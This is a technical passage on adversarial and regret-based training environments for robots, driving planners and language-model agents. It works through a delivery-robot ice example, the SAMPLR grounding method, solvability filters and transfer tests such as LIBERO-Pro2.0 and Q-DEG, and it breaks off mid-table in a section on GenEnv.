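A generator that searches for high regret may expose the delivery robot to ice, scaffolding and crowds far more often than they occur in the town. The extra practice does no harm if the robot can detect these conditions before it has to act. If it can't, its best action depends on how common they are, which the generator has changed in training. The robot may then do worse on ordinary trips than it would have without the extra practice.

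### Fast or slow on pavement that may be icy

Suppose the robot has to choose its speed before it can tell whether there is ice. Fast travel earns 10 points without ice and −100 on ice, and slow travel earns 6 either way. If a fraction q of trips have ice, fast travel averages

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q,

which is more than 6 as long as q is below 4/110, or about 3.6 percent. In the town, 1 percent of trips have ice, so fast travel averages 8.9. If the generator puts ice on half of the training levels, fast travel averages −45 there, and the robot learns to go slowly. That is the right answer for its training levels, but in the town it earns a third less than it could.

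The problem remains at the minimax regret equilibrium. On a clear level, slow travel has a regret of 10 − 6 = 4. On an icy level, fast travel has a regret of 6 − (−100) = 106. A robot that travels fast with probability f has a regret of 4(1 − f) on clear levels and 106f on icy ones. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at f = 4/110, or about 3.6 percent.

| Policy | Clear pavement | Icy pavement | Average with 1% ice | Largest regret |
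|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 10 | −100 | 8.9 | 106 |
| Always slow | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 4 |
| Fast 3.6% of the time | 6.1 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 3.9 |

The mixture satisfies claim B with the tightest possible bound, since its remaining regret is irreducible, but it earns 2.8 points less per trip than a robot that always travels fast. The adversary causes this without exaggerating much. At equilibrium it puts ice on only 3.6 percent of levels, just enough to remove the advantage of travelling fast.

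### When the change in frequency matters

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues named this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022). The curriculum is the changing set of training levels, and covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs an agent sees in training and those it sees in use. Jiang and colleagues call the usual robustness guarantees "misleading" for agents that face this shift.

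Their analysis starts from what the agent has seen and done so far in a run, its history τ. The expected return of a policy π from that point is an average over the levels θ that the agent might be in:

V(π | τ) = Σ P(θ | τ) V(π | τ, θ), where P(θ | τ) ∝ P(θ) P(τ | θ).

The generator changes only P(θ), the frequency of each level. If the history identifies the level, P(θ | τ) is 1 for that level, so the change doesn't affect the best action. A robot with a reliable ice sensor would slow down only on ice and average 9.96 points in the town, however common ice was in training. This holds only if the training levels include every level that can occur in deployment.

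The change can matter when the history leaves some parameters uncertain. Jiang and colleagues call these parameters aleatoric, whether they are truly random or just impractical to find out.

The problem remains when the robot has partial evidence of ice. Suppose its camera sees a sheen on 90 percent of icy pavements and on 10 percent of clear ones. In the town, where 1 percent of pavements are icy, a pavement with a sheen has an 8 percent chance of being icy, and one without a sheen has a 0.1 percent chance. The robot should slow down there only when it sees a sheen, which earns it about 9.5 points per trip. In training, where half of the levels have ice, a pavement without a sheen still has a 10 percent chance of being icy. That is above the 3.6 percent threshold, so the robot learns to go slowly everywhere and ignore useful information from its camera.

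The shift is harmless if the same action is best at both frequencies. For example, fast travel would still be the better choice if the share of icy levels rose from 1 to 3 percent. Domain randomization can cause the same problem as an adversary, because a developer who turns ice on or off at random also gets ice on half of the levels.

### Drawing the hidden condition at its real frequency

The simplest correction takes the hidden condition out of the generator's control. The generator still chooses the street, the bins and the pedestrians, and the simulator then adds ice to 1 percent of the levels at random. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding.

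The test is a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct in each level, and the agent cannot tell which. The apple is correct 70 percent of the time and earns 3 points when it is, for an average of 2.1. The banana is correct 30 percent of the time and earns 10 points when it is, for an average of 3.0, so the agent should always choose the banana.

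After 200 million steps, agents trained with domain randomization at the real frequencies averaged about 1.0 because they had trouble getting through the rooms. Robust prioritized level replay did worst because it kept changing how often the apple was correct, so the agent never settled on a fruit. With naive grounding, the same replay method could vary only the rooms. Its agents solved more complex layouts and learned to choose the banana whenever they reached the end. Uncorrected replay did less harm when the apple's real frequency was further from 10/13, where both fruits are equally good.

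Naive grounding works well here because the correct fruit affects only the final reward. Ice also affects the trip itself, since a robot that starts to slide has to steer out of the slide. With ice on 1 percent of levels, the robot gets very little practice at that.

### SAMPLR: practice on ice, decisions at the real odds

To keep the extra practice without distorting the agent's decisions, Jiang and colleagues developed Sample-Matched PLR, or SAMPLR. It chooses levels by replaying those with high estimated regret, so it can pick as many icy ones as it likes, but it changes what the agent learns from each step:

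1. At each step of a run, the method calculates how likely each hidden condition is, given the real frequencies and everything the agent has met so far. This is the true posterior.
2. It copies the exact physical state into a second simulator and redraws the unseen conditions ahead from that posterior.
3. The agent acts in the second simulator, and the policy update uses the reward and next state from there.
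4. The original run continues on the icy level, so the agent still reaches the unusual situations that the level leads to.

For example, suppose the replayed street is covered in ice. At the start, the robot has no evidence of ice, so the second simulator almost always shows it a clear pavement, and the robot learns to set off fast. After sliding on several paving slabs, the robot has good evidence of ice, so the second simulator puts more ice ahead and the robot learns to slow down.

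Jiang and colleagues prove that if an agent trains to within ε of the best policy on the highest-regret levels, its decisions are within ε of the best in the situations that arise on every level, judged by real-world probabilities. Training at the real frequencies guarantees only that average performance is within ε of the best, so losses in rare situations can still be large. The stronger guarantee requires an adversary that finds the worst levels, so using estimated regret weakens it, just as it weakens the original theorem.

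"Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design" tests SAMPLR in a car-racing simulator with black ice. The car cannot see the ice and can neither accelerate nor brake on it. Each training track had its own ice rate. The average across tracks was about 6 percent, and most tracks were below it. The posterior probability of ice on the next section of track is 23 percent after ten sections of which five were icy, and 4 percent after ten clear sections.

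The agents trained for five million steps and then drove on longer and more complex Formula 1 tracks. The figures are average returns over ten training runs, with standard errors:

| Ice on test tracks | Domain randomization | Robust prioritized level replay | Replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as in training | 581 ± 23 | 543 ± 21 | 618 ± 6 | 616 ± 6 |
| 20% | 332 ± 63 | 323 ± 60 | 363 ± 15 | 393 ± 13 |
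| 40% | 95 ± 41 | 43 ± 38 | 75 ± 39 | 195 ± 11 |
| 60% | −76 ± 24 | −115 ± 12 | −79 ± 25 | −1 ± 17 |
| 80% | −131 ± 11 | −151 ± 6 | −139 ± 9 | −111 ± 7 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding at the usual ice rates and much better at 40 and 60 percent. It used half as many policy updates as domain randomization. But at ice rates of 60 percent and above, no method produced good driving.

In the experiment, uncorrected replay gave the agent less ice than domain randomization did, probably because clear tracks offer higher returns and therefore more room for regret. The experiment therefore doesn't show a car becoming too cautious. It supports the general claim that shifted frequencies harm ordinary performance, but the generator may shift them in either direction, so developers have to measure how often each hidden condition appeared in training rather than assume it appeared too often.

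### What SAMPLR needs

SAMPLR requires a simulator that can return to an exact state mid-run. Most simulators can do this or can be adapted to do it, but a street is harder to copy than a racetrack because the copy has to include what each simulated pedestrian is about to do. The extra simulation also takes time. SAMPLR trained for 42 hours in the racing experiment, compared with 24 for each of the other methods.

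The method also needs the real frequencies and a rule for updating them from evidence. In the racing experiment both were exact, because the researchers had set the ice distribution themselves and each section of a track froze independently. Real ice collects in shade and under leaking gutters, so ice on one slab is strong evidence about the next slab but weak evidence about the next street. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the frequencies from data but warn that a biased estimate can produce a biased policy.

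The closer the estimate is to the threshold, the more accurate it has to be. If 4 of 400 sampled winter trips had ice, the true rate is very probably between 0.3 and 2.5 percent, and fast travel is the better choice throughout that range. If 12 of 400 had ice, the range is about 1.6 to 5.2 percent, which includes the threshold, so the sample doesn't show which speed is better.

### When the designer wants caution

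Grounding assumes that the developers know the frequencies and want the best average, and there are good reasons to question both.

A company may not have reliable figures for how often ice occurs in a new town, and the rate may differ between towns. In a town with ice on 8 percent of trips, a robot that always travels fast averages only 1.2 points. Minimax regret has the advantage of not needing a frequency. In his thesis, Jiang objects to plain randomization partly because it requires "arbitrary distributional assumptions", and a guessed ice rate is one. Liu and Feng write that for self-driving cars, overestimating how dangerously other road users behave leads to excessive caution, and underestimating it leads to unexpected failures.

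The objection about averages is stronger. Over 100 trips, the fast robot gains 4 points on each of 99 clear trips and loses 106 on the icy one, for a net gain of 290. Most people would accept that trade if the icy trip ends with a broken parcel. But if the robot breaks someone's hip, that person gets nothing from the 99 faster deliveries, and no later gain reverses the injury. Even a robot that SAMPLR had trained perfectly would travel fast here, because the method optimizes average reward at the given frequency of ice.

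Part of this dispute is about the reward. If the developers score a fall on ice at −1,000 instead of −100, the threshold drops to 0.4 percent, and slow travel becomes the better choice in the town even at the real frequency of ice. They could also impose a speed limit whenever the temperature is near freezing, or assume more ice than they have measured. Others can inspect all of these choices. Relying on the generator to make the robot cautious is much worse, because the amount of caution then depends on which levels happened to score highly. In the racing experiment, relying on the generator would have meant less practice on ice.

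### Scenarios with no way out

Driving researchers also worry about scenarios that no driver could survive. An exact regret-maximizing adversary would ignore these, but many driving generators search for collisions instead. Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024) warned in *FREA* that such a search often ends in unavoidable crashes. Their generator therefore rewards other vehicles for dangerous behaviour only while a network trained on recorded driving estimates that the car still has a safe way out. *SaFeR* (2026) describes unavoidable crashes as a continuing problem and uses a similar limit.

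Suppose a cyclist rides into the delivery robot from behind in every version of a scenario. Steering and braking make no difference, so the robot learns nothing about avoiding cyclists and may learn only that setting off leads to a large penalty. In a barely solvable scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the robot can stop in time only if it was already crawling. If training makes this scenario common, the robot may learn to crawl past every van. That makes sense if pedestrians often step out, but it wastes a lot of time if they do so once in 10,000 vans.

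Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Attacks to Curricula* that unsolvable scenarios make driving agents overcautious, and they built a training method, AlignADV, to avoid such scenarios. In a driving simulator, they replayed 480 nine-second traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, using 382 for training and 98 for testing.

The method changes both the generator and the way it selects scenarios:

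1. A trajectory-prediction network proposes 32 paths for one other vehicle in a recorded scene.
2. A rule-based expert that knows every vehicle's future movements drives the car against each path. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a crash and completes at least 85 percent of the route.
3. Fine-tuning on pairs of paths makes the network more likely to produce the solvable one. If every path in a scene is unsolvable, the path on which the expert gets further is preferred.
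4. During training, another network predicts the current agent's chance of success, p, in each scenario. The method then selects scenarios in proportion to 1 − p.

Mei and colleagues call this approach learnability-guided, but 1 − p is not the learnability score. The 1 − p score performed poorly in the JaxNav experiments once the levels included unsolvable ones, so filtering out unsolvable levels is sensible.

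Fine-tuning reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, or from about 4 percent to 0.1 percent. The solvable paths remained dangerous. Their shortest time to collision averaged 0.58 seconds before and after fine-tuning. The table compares the trained agents in recorded and adversarial traffic. CAT is the earlier collision-seeking generator.

| Training | Crashes, normal | Route completed, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route completed, adversarial |
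|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| CAT | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
| Solvable scenarios, random selection | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Full AlignADV | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

The full method did best in both kinds of traffic, and it reached a crash rate below 16 percent in normal traffic with 41 percent fewer training steps than CAT. In normal traffic, choosing the right scenarios seems to have mattered more than making them solvable. Solvable scenarios alone reduced the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points compared with CAT, which is less than the variation between training runs. Selecting by predicted success reduced it by a further 3 points. Selecting solvable scenarios by fixed difficulty ratings or by the agent's past results gave almost the same crash rate as selecting them at random.

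These results are weak evidence for overcaution. Agents trained with CAT crashed less and completed more of their routes in normal traffic than agents trained only on recorded traffic, although some of CAT's scenarios were unsolvable. Mei and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that such scenarios make agents too conservative, but did not measure hesitation or needless braking themselves. Only 4 percent of paths were unsolvable, so the effect may have been too small to notice.

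The solvability test can't replace grounding. The expert knows in advance that the pedestrian will step out from behind the van, so the scenario counts as solvable even if no robot with ordinary sensors could see the danger in time. Icy levels would also pass, because an expert who knew about the ice would go slowly.

### Ordinary and rare results side by side

Developers can detect most of these problems by reporting ordinary performance alongside rare-case performance. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) show why both are necessary in *RiskStage*. They fine-tuned three driving models on mixes of 0 to 100 percent adversarial scenes, after reducing the share of inescapable conflicts from 15 to 1 percent. On adversarial test scenes, all three models had the fewest collisions after training on the 100 percent mix. But in a simulator where the car's actions changed what happened next, they scored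 highest with 25 or 50 percent. One model's score rose from 0.331 without adversarial scenes to 0.413 with 25 percent. The simulator test had only ten scenarios, so the best percentage is uncertain, but a team that looked only at adversarial scenes would have chosen the 100 percent mix.

Adversarial training doesn't always involve a trade-off, since the same models could also have fewer collisions on the original scenes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports results for recorded and adversarial traffic side by side, and two route planners became safer but less efficient. Progress on one problem may also create another, a pattern that Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's vehicle test centre, calls the "seesaw problem" in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026).

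For the delivery robot, the ordinary test should use streets drawn at random from the town's logs, with ice and other hidden conditions at their measured frequencies. The developers should report completed deliveries, travel times and unnecessary stops as well as collisions, because a robot can avoid collisions by making no deliveries. For the rare-case test, they should list each condition separately, along with how often it appeared in training and how often it occurs in the town. They should also run both tests on a second robot, trained with hidden conditions at their real frequencies, to see whether the first robot performs worse on ordinary streets.

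To get a combined figure for the town, the developers have to weight each condition by its real frequency rather than take a simple average. If the clear and icy tests count equally, the robot that always travels fast scores −45 and the one that always travels slowly scores 6. The robot learned to go slowly in training because of this same comparison.

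## What tests outside the training generator have found

Test results combined with real frequencies can predict how the robot will perform in the town only if it behaves the same way on real streets as on the test streets. So far, all of the delivery robot's test streets have come from the simulator that trained it. Researchers have tested other agents in conditions further from their training, using hand-drawn mazes, changed physics, a second simulator, recorded photographs and a physical arm. Most of these agents trained with generators that searched for failures, collisions or half-solved tasks rather than regret, so the results are evidence about generated training environments in general and only indirectly about the minimax regret theorem.

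### Hand-drawn mazes and terrains

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on hand-designed mazes, including a labyrinth. Parker-Holder and colleagues did the same for ACCEL and also tested a two-legged walker on stairs, gaps and stumps. Both methods beat domain randomization on the harder layouts. In later runs by Mead and colleagues, ACCEL led by 10 to 15 percentage points on hand-designed mazes.

The test layouts were new to the agent, but they use the same tiles and walls as the training mazes, so the generator could in principle have built all of them. The tests show whether training included enough useful levels, but they provide little evidence about situations the simulator cannot represent. They support claim A, that the agent beats a baseline on named tests. They can also count against claim B, the regret bound on every level, because the agent's worst-case regret is at least as large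 as its regret on any solvable maze it fails.

### Changed physics

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) compared 14 robust reinforcement-learning algorithms with 6 standard ones on simulated walking, arm-movement, navigation and driving tasks. After training, the researchers froze each policy and changed one property at a time, such as gravity, motor strength, friction or wind. They grouped the changes into four levels of severity. For a hopping robot, gravity changed by 10 percent at the mildest level and 40 percent at the most severe. The study covered 220 such conditions, with five training runs per algorithm.

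On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and a good reference policy about 100, the robust algorithms led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 points at the most severe, where both groups scored lower. This supports claim A for the robust algorithms as a group, but their lead was smallest on the changes furthest from training, which most resemble corner cases.

An algorithm's intended purpose was a poor predictor of its strengths. The version of domain randomization used to train walking robots varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10 percent, so three of the four severity levels lay outside its training range. In a separate comparison on the hopping robot, domain randomization did best with changed physics and with delayed actions, although it had not trained on delays. An algorithm trained against disturbed sensor readings did best with both disturbed sensors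 and disturbed actions.

Only one of the 14 algorithms, PLR-PVL, comes from unsupervised environment design. It learns from a fixed set of recorded runs, without interacting with the simulator. It fits several predictive models to the recordings, treats each model as a level, and learns from whichever one gives the highest positive value loss. Chen and colleagues used three models that differed only in their random seeds. All three were fitted to recordings made under ordinary gravity, so the levels include almost nothing like the test conditions. The paper reports that PLR-PVL and two other algorithms that use learned models scored, averaged together, 2.5 points more than the algorithm they build on, with a 95 percent interval from −0.3 to 4.9. This is weak evidence for choosing levels by estimated regret, and even weaker evidence about exact regret.

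The researchers also applied several changes at once to two of the strongest algorithms, using ranges from earlier robot projects. Both algorithms scored less than half of what they normally do, which was worse than under any single change. For the hopping robot, delay alone cut the score by about two thirds, because a late correction makes it fall over. A four-wheeled delivery robot would probably suffer less from delay, so its developers cannot assume that the changes that matter most for another robot also matter most for theirs.

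A policy can also succeed at its task while failing in another way. In a simulation, two policies controlling a robot arm opened a drawer in about 99.6 percent of runs, but one kept within its allowance for joint strain in 84 percent of runs and the other never did. Likewise, a delivery robot could complete nearly every delivery while brushing past pedestrians, and a test that counted only deliveries would miss this. Evidence for claim C, a stated failure rate, therefore has to count every kind of failure the claim covers.

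### Changes that break robot models

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train these models largely on recorded demonstrations. The benchmark *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 robot policies, most of which are vision-language-action models, on simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It includes 22 changes made before a run starts and 20 made during the run.

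Without changes, the policies succeeded in 63.8 to 98.5 percent of runs. The table shows how they did with changes made before the run. The averages give each policy equal weight.

| What changed | Average success, 17 policies | Lowest and highest policy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89% | 64–98% |
| Wording of the instruction | 87% | 46–97% |
| Surroundings | 74% | 38–89% |
| Robot's starting state or calibration | 70% | 19–98% |
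| Camera and other observations | 47% | 5–71% |
| Task conditions, such as object positions and obstacles | 45% | 25–64% |
| Execution of actions | 10% | 0–87% |

Success under unchanged conditions did not predict success under changed ones well. FastWAM succeeded in 97.8 percent of unchanged runs but in only 5.2 percent of runs with changed observations. When the way actions were executed changed, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded in 5 percent of runs or fewer, while the other two succeeded in 72 and 87 percent. Two policies whose developers had aimed for robustness lost an average of 33 and 35 percentage points, compared with about 32 for all policies.

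Changes during a run reduced success by 26.5 points on average. A policy that copes with a change before the run may fail when the same change happens during it, and the reverse is also possible. LingBot-VA succeeded in 57 percent of runs when the place to put the object moved before the run and in 29 percent when it moved during the run. When the camera changed, LingBot-VA succeeded in 6 percent of runs if the change came before the run and 61 percent if it came during it. A pavement that is already closed and a barrier that a worker puts down in front of the delivery robot are therefore separate test cases.

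The most worrying results come from tests that combine changes. The policy π0.5 succeeded in 70 percent of runs under one change and 92.5 percent under another, but in only 12.5 percent with both. If the two changes caused failures independently, it would have succeeded in about 65 percent. Four other policies did about as badly on the same pair, and all five did no better on two related combinations.

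The 12.5 percent score may mean that these combinations made most of the tasks practically impossible, since a policy that always solved one of the eight test tasks and never solved the other seven would score the same. The benchmark's developers used six rounds of human review to check that the changed tasks were still feasible, but each of the 1,648 variants they reviewed contains only one change. But another combination also caused failures. π0.5 handled a disturbance to the arm well when nothing else changed, and rewording the instruction alone did not lower its success rate, but it succeeded in only 17.5 percent of runs with both. Even if the delivery robot passes separate tests with scaffolding, rain and an oncoming wheelchair user, its developers would still have to test all three together.

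*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also includes a small experiment in which the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on eight tasks, with ten demonstrations each, and tested it on eight different tasks with the same five kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9 to 70.1 percent. Most of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8 to 96.3 percent. With a changed camera, it rose only from 8.1 to 20.8 percent. The fine-tuned policy applied what it had learned to new tasks, which supports claim A, but the experiment did not test it on kinds of change missing from its training.

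In a separate test of five policies, making the robot wait after a disturbance also raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of them, but lowered it by 16 points for the fifth. If a delivery robot can safely stop when something unexpected happens, its developers should test that behaviour along with the trained policy.

These results do not establish a failure rate for real use, because the benchmark's averages weight each individual change about equally, however often it occurs in practice. They do show that developers cannot infer claim C from a high score under ordinary conditions. If a policy fails under foreseeable changes and those failures can hurt someone, it cannot meet claim D, that it never fails catastrophically.

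### Driving in a second simulator

Testing an agent in a different simulator can show whether it has merely adapted to the quirks of the one it was trained in. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer et al., October 2026) describes such a test for SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, two driving planners that turn camera images into a path for the car.

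The researchers first examined why the planners crashed. In about 96 percent of collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle and still chosen a bad path. They therefore left the perception layers alone and generated scenes that target the planning layers:

1. They copied the planner's planning layers and connected them to a simple map of the scene in place of camera images. This let them calculate how a small change in another vehicle's movements would affect the planned path.
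2. They adjusted that vehicle's acceleration and steering to cause a collision. A grid of approach angles and timings kept the search from finding the same collision repeatedly.
3. With the attacking vehicle's path fixed, a solver looked for a path that would keep the car at least four metres away after a one-second reaction delay. The researchers discarded the 15 percent of attacks for which it found none.
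4. They turned 50 of the remaining scenes into realistic video and trained the planner to follow the escape path, mixing these scenes with ordinary driving.

This objective is close to regret. If escaping counts as 1 and crashing as 0, every scene where the planner crashes but an escape exists has a regret of 1. However, the solver is given the attacker's whole path in advance, much like the expert in AlignADV, so a car with ordinary sensors might not be able to find the escape. The search also looks for collisions first and checks for an escape only afterwards.

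The test used NeuroNCAP, which other researchers had built. It reconstructs real scenes, adds a stationary, oncoming or crossing vehicle, and lets the planner's decisions determine what the car sees next. The table gives collision rates after training on different sets of 50 scenes, averaged over three training runs:

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
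| Recovery from the car's own small errors | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted threats | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Close passes not aimed at any planner | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Generated against the other planner | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Generated against the same planner | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Each planner improved most when it trained on scenes generated against itself, which supports the idea of adapting levels to the current policy. Seyam and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from targeting the specific planner. The evidence for this is strong for DiffusionDrive, which improved by 18.3 points with its own scenes but only 6.7 with the other planner's. It is much weaker for SparseDrive, which improved by 15.8 points with its own scenes and 12.3 with the other planner's, so most of its benefit seems to have come from practising dangerous encounters of any kind.

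A saved collection of difficult streets may therefore lose much of its value when the developers replace the delivery robot's network. It would also be a poor test of the new network, because the streets target the old one's weaknesses.

On normal recorded drives, both planners had slightly lower collision rates than before, although their paths differed slightly more from those of the human drivers. The results support claim A in a simulator that the generator did not use, which is better evidence than a test on held-out levels from the same source. But the 12.2 percent collision rate comes from staged threats and is not an estimate for real roads. Each scene had only one attacking vehicle, and none had a pedestrian or cyclist as a threat, so the experiment covers few of the encounters that matter on a pavement.

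### Recorded images of real streets

Testing on recorded real images removes one difference between simulation and deployment, but the recording doesn't change in response to what the agent does. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) included both kinds of test for SCENGE, a generator of dangerous traffic scenes, in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*.

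SCENGE starts with a description of an ordinary scene. A language model uses traffic rules, driving-test questions and a list of typical crashes to add a threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck. The generator then selects several background vehicles and adjusts their paths to block the car's view and leave it less room. The objective is to make a crash more likely, and it doesn't compare the car with a better driver. A high collision rate may therefore reflect either a weakness in the agent or a scene where a crash was unavoidable.

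The researchers trained a reinforcement-learning driver on scenes from eight routes for each of eight traffic situations, then tested it on each situation's remaining two routes. It crashed in 3.1 percent of test scenes, compared with 4.3 percent for a driver trained with ChatScene, the best of five earlier generators, and 13.5 to 21.6 percent for drivers trained with the other four. The paper's text describes 3.1 percent as the reduction, but its table gives it as the collision rate. This supports claim A on new routes, although the types of situation were the same as in training.

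To test on real images, Liu and colleagues chose 140 short segments from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, looking for hidden risks such as a person standing at the roadside. The trained driver chose paths 21.7 percent closer to the recorded ones than the original driver did. This is encouraging evidence that the training did not depend entirely on simulated images.

The improvement on recorded driving is weak evidence about safety, though. The next image is the same whatever the driver decides, so the driver can neither crash nor recover from a mistake. How close a path is to the recorded one also doesn't show whether it is safe. The researchers picked the segments, so the improvement does not apply to recorded driving as a whole.

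The results for DiffusionDrive show how misleading tests on fixed recordings can be. Seyam and colleagues also tested it on videos that did not react to its decisions. Training on close passes not aimed at any planner reduced its collision rate on these videos from 1.67 to 0.63 percent, the best result of any training set. In the simulator that did react, the same training left its collision rate at 38.8 percent, slightly worse than before.

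SCENGE also tested a real car on a closed road, staging two of the generated situations 15 times each. The car failed to react properly in 11 of the trials with a pedestrian and 9 of the trials with a scooter. These results show that the generated situations can also be hard for a real vehicle. They are not evidence that training on SCENGE makes a real car safer, because the trials did not test the trained driver.

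### A real robot arm

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) introduced Q-DEG, a method that went from generated environments to physical trials. Q-DEG changes the surroundings of a simulated robot arm, finds settings where the arm often fails, and trains the arm's model on its occasional successes in those settings.

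The search covers 25 parameters, which set the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the lamp, and the colours of the table and its reflections. If a change would make the instruction false, a repair step corrects it. For example, it moves a bowl back towards the plate if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate. Each new environment gets four trial runs, and its score is

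score = 0 if all four runs fail; otherwise the share of runs that fail.

The highest possible score is 0.75, for one success in four attempts. Q-DEG maximizes feasible failure, not regret. The two are similar on a solvable task with a fixed outcome, because the best possible success rate is 1 and the robot's failure rate equals its regret. They differ when the outcome depends on chance, because even a perfect robot, which has zero regret, sometimes fails.

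The rule of discarding an environment after four failures causes another difference. If a robot succeeds one time in ten, four runs include a success only 34 percent of the time, so the search usually discards the environment even though the regret there is 0.9. The practical regret estimates have the same weakness, because they also give no credit to levels where the agent always fails.

Q-DEG is designed to find varied environments. It records the model's internal activations at the start of each run and reduces them to two coordinates on a 100-by-100 grid. An environment is valuable if it causes more failures than earlier ones in its grid cell, so the search gains little from finding similar environments again. From each environment with mixed results, Q-DEG keeps the shortest successful run. The model then learns to imitate these runs, along with a tenth of its original training data,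 without reinforcement learning at this stage.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to three vision-language-action models on ten tasks from LIBERO, the benchmark that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* extends. For comparison, they also generated environments by small random changes and by CMA-ES, a search for failures without the reward for variety. They held back a fifth of the environments from each method for testing. The table gives success rates before and after training with Q-DEG:

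| Test environments | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default tasks | 97% → 90% | 96% → 94% | 98% → 96% |
| Random changes | 29% → 49% | 56% → 78% | 77% → 88% |
| CMA-ES | 28% → 30% | 46% → 76% | 55% → 58% |
| Q-DEG | 55% → 56% | 47% → 69% | 38% → 82% |

All three models improved on all three difficult sets, by up to 43.8 points, but π0-FAST hardly improved on the environments from either search for failures. For every model, training with Q-DEG gave better average results across the four sets than training with either alternative, though for π0.5 its lead over CMA-ES was less than two points. The random and CMA-ES sets are partly independent of Q-DEG because other procedures chose them, but they use the same simulator and the same 25 parameters.

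Failures on default tasks roughly tripled after the training, from 3.2 to 10.4 percent of runs for π0-FAST and from 1.6 to 4.4 percent for π0.5. The loss looks smaller as a change in success rate, which fell from 96.8 to 89.6 percent for π0-FAST and from 98.4 to 95.6 percent for π0.5.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how common the difficult conditions are. π0.5 lost 2.8 points on the default tasks and gained 43.8 on the Q-DEG set. If a robot's work consisted only of default tasks and environments like those in the Q-DEG set, the training would reduce failures overall only if the difficult environments made up more than about 6 percent of the work. Below that share, the training would increase failures. The experiment supports claim A on the difficult sets but does not support claim C.

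The physical test used a Kinova arm and two tasks, reaching for a bowl in the centre of a table and reaching for a bowl next to a plate. The researchers trained π0.5 on 40 simulated demonstrations of each task. They then made three improved versions, using random changes, CMA-ES or Q-DEG, and gave the original an equal amount of further training on its demonstrations. Each version had 20 real trials per task. A trial succeeded if the gripper got around the rim of the right bowl within three minutes. The arm did not have to lift the bowl.

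The version trained with Q-DEG did better than the other three, which often moved to the same wrong places. In the second task, the original model often went to an empty area to the upper right of the bowl, and the CMA-ES version often ended up to its lower right. Zhao and colleagues conclude from where the gripper stopped that these models had learned positions common in their training data rather than how to find the bowl.

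That explanation fits the simulation results. CMA-ES found about as many usable environments as Q-DEG for two of the three models, but its environments clustered around a few arrangements that caused many failures. A model that imitates successes in nearly identical scenes can do well by repeating nearly identical movements. The random changes stayed close to the default scene, which causes a similar problem. However, none of the experiments varied only the diversity of the training set, so other differences between the sets may have contributed.

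Sampling the parameters more widely did not solve the problem. When the researchers drew them uniformly from their full ranges, 3,200 trial runs produced no environment where π0-FAST sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Uniform sampling produced about 179 such environments for π0.5, and the model trained on them succeeded in 72 percent of the Q-DEG test environments, compared with 82 percent after training with Q-DEG.

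Twenty trials per task are enough to reveal a large difference between models, and this supports claim A on two physical tasks. They are far too few to establish a low failure rate, because even a model that succeeded in all 20 could have a true failure rate of up to 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Q-DEG selects for feasible failure and trains by imitation, so its success on a real arm does not show that a policy trained on high-regret levels would transfer equally well. The delivery-robot team could test this by adapting the design. They would need to run at least two robots on the same real pavements, with the same hardware and the same amount of training, one trained on high-regret streets and one with domain randomization. Zhao and colleagues alternated between models during their trials so that changes in the room would not favour one of them. Alternating is even more important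 on a street, where the light and the crowds change by the hour.

### Generated tasks for language-model agents

Language-model agents carry out tasks by calling software tools, searching for information or giving commands in a text-based world. Their environments can consist almost entirely of text, so another language model can write them. In *GenEnv*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (December 2025) trained an agent and a task generator together, starting both from the language model Qwen2.5-7B.

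The generator writes a batch of tasks, each with a way to check the answer, and the agent attempts them. If the agent succeeds on a share p of the batch, the generator's reward is

exp(−β(p − 0.5)²),

where β sets how quickly the reward falls as p moves away from one half. The agent then trains on the tasks, and the generator trains to write more tasks like those that earned it a high reward. Batches with a success rate below 40 or above 60 percent do not count towards the generator's training.

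This ranks tasks in the same order as the learnability score, since p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)². Guo and colleagues justify the choice by showing that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected squared size of a training update is proportional to p(1 − p), so the training signal is strongest on tasks the agent solves half the time.

The generator's reward is as low for a solvable task that the agent always fails as for one it always solves. Like learnability in general, this reward is therefore not regret, so even perfect training would give no bound for claim B.

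The researchers tested the agent on five public benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Skill | Before | After |
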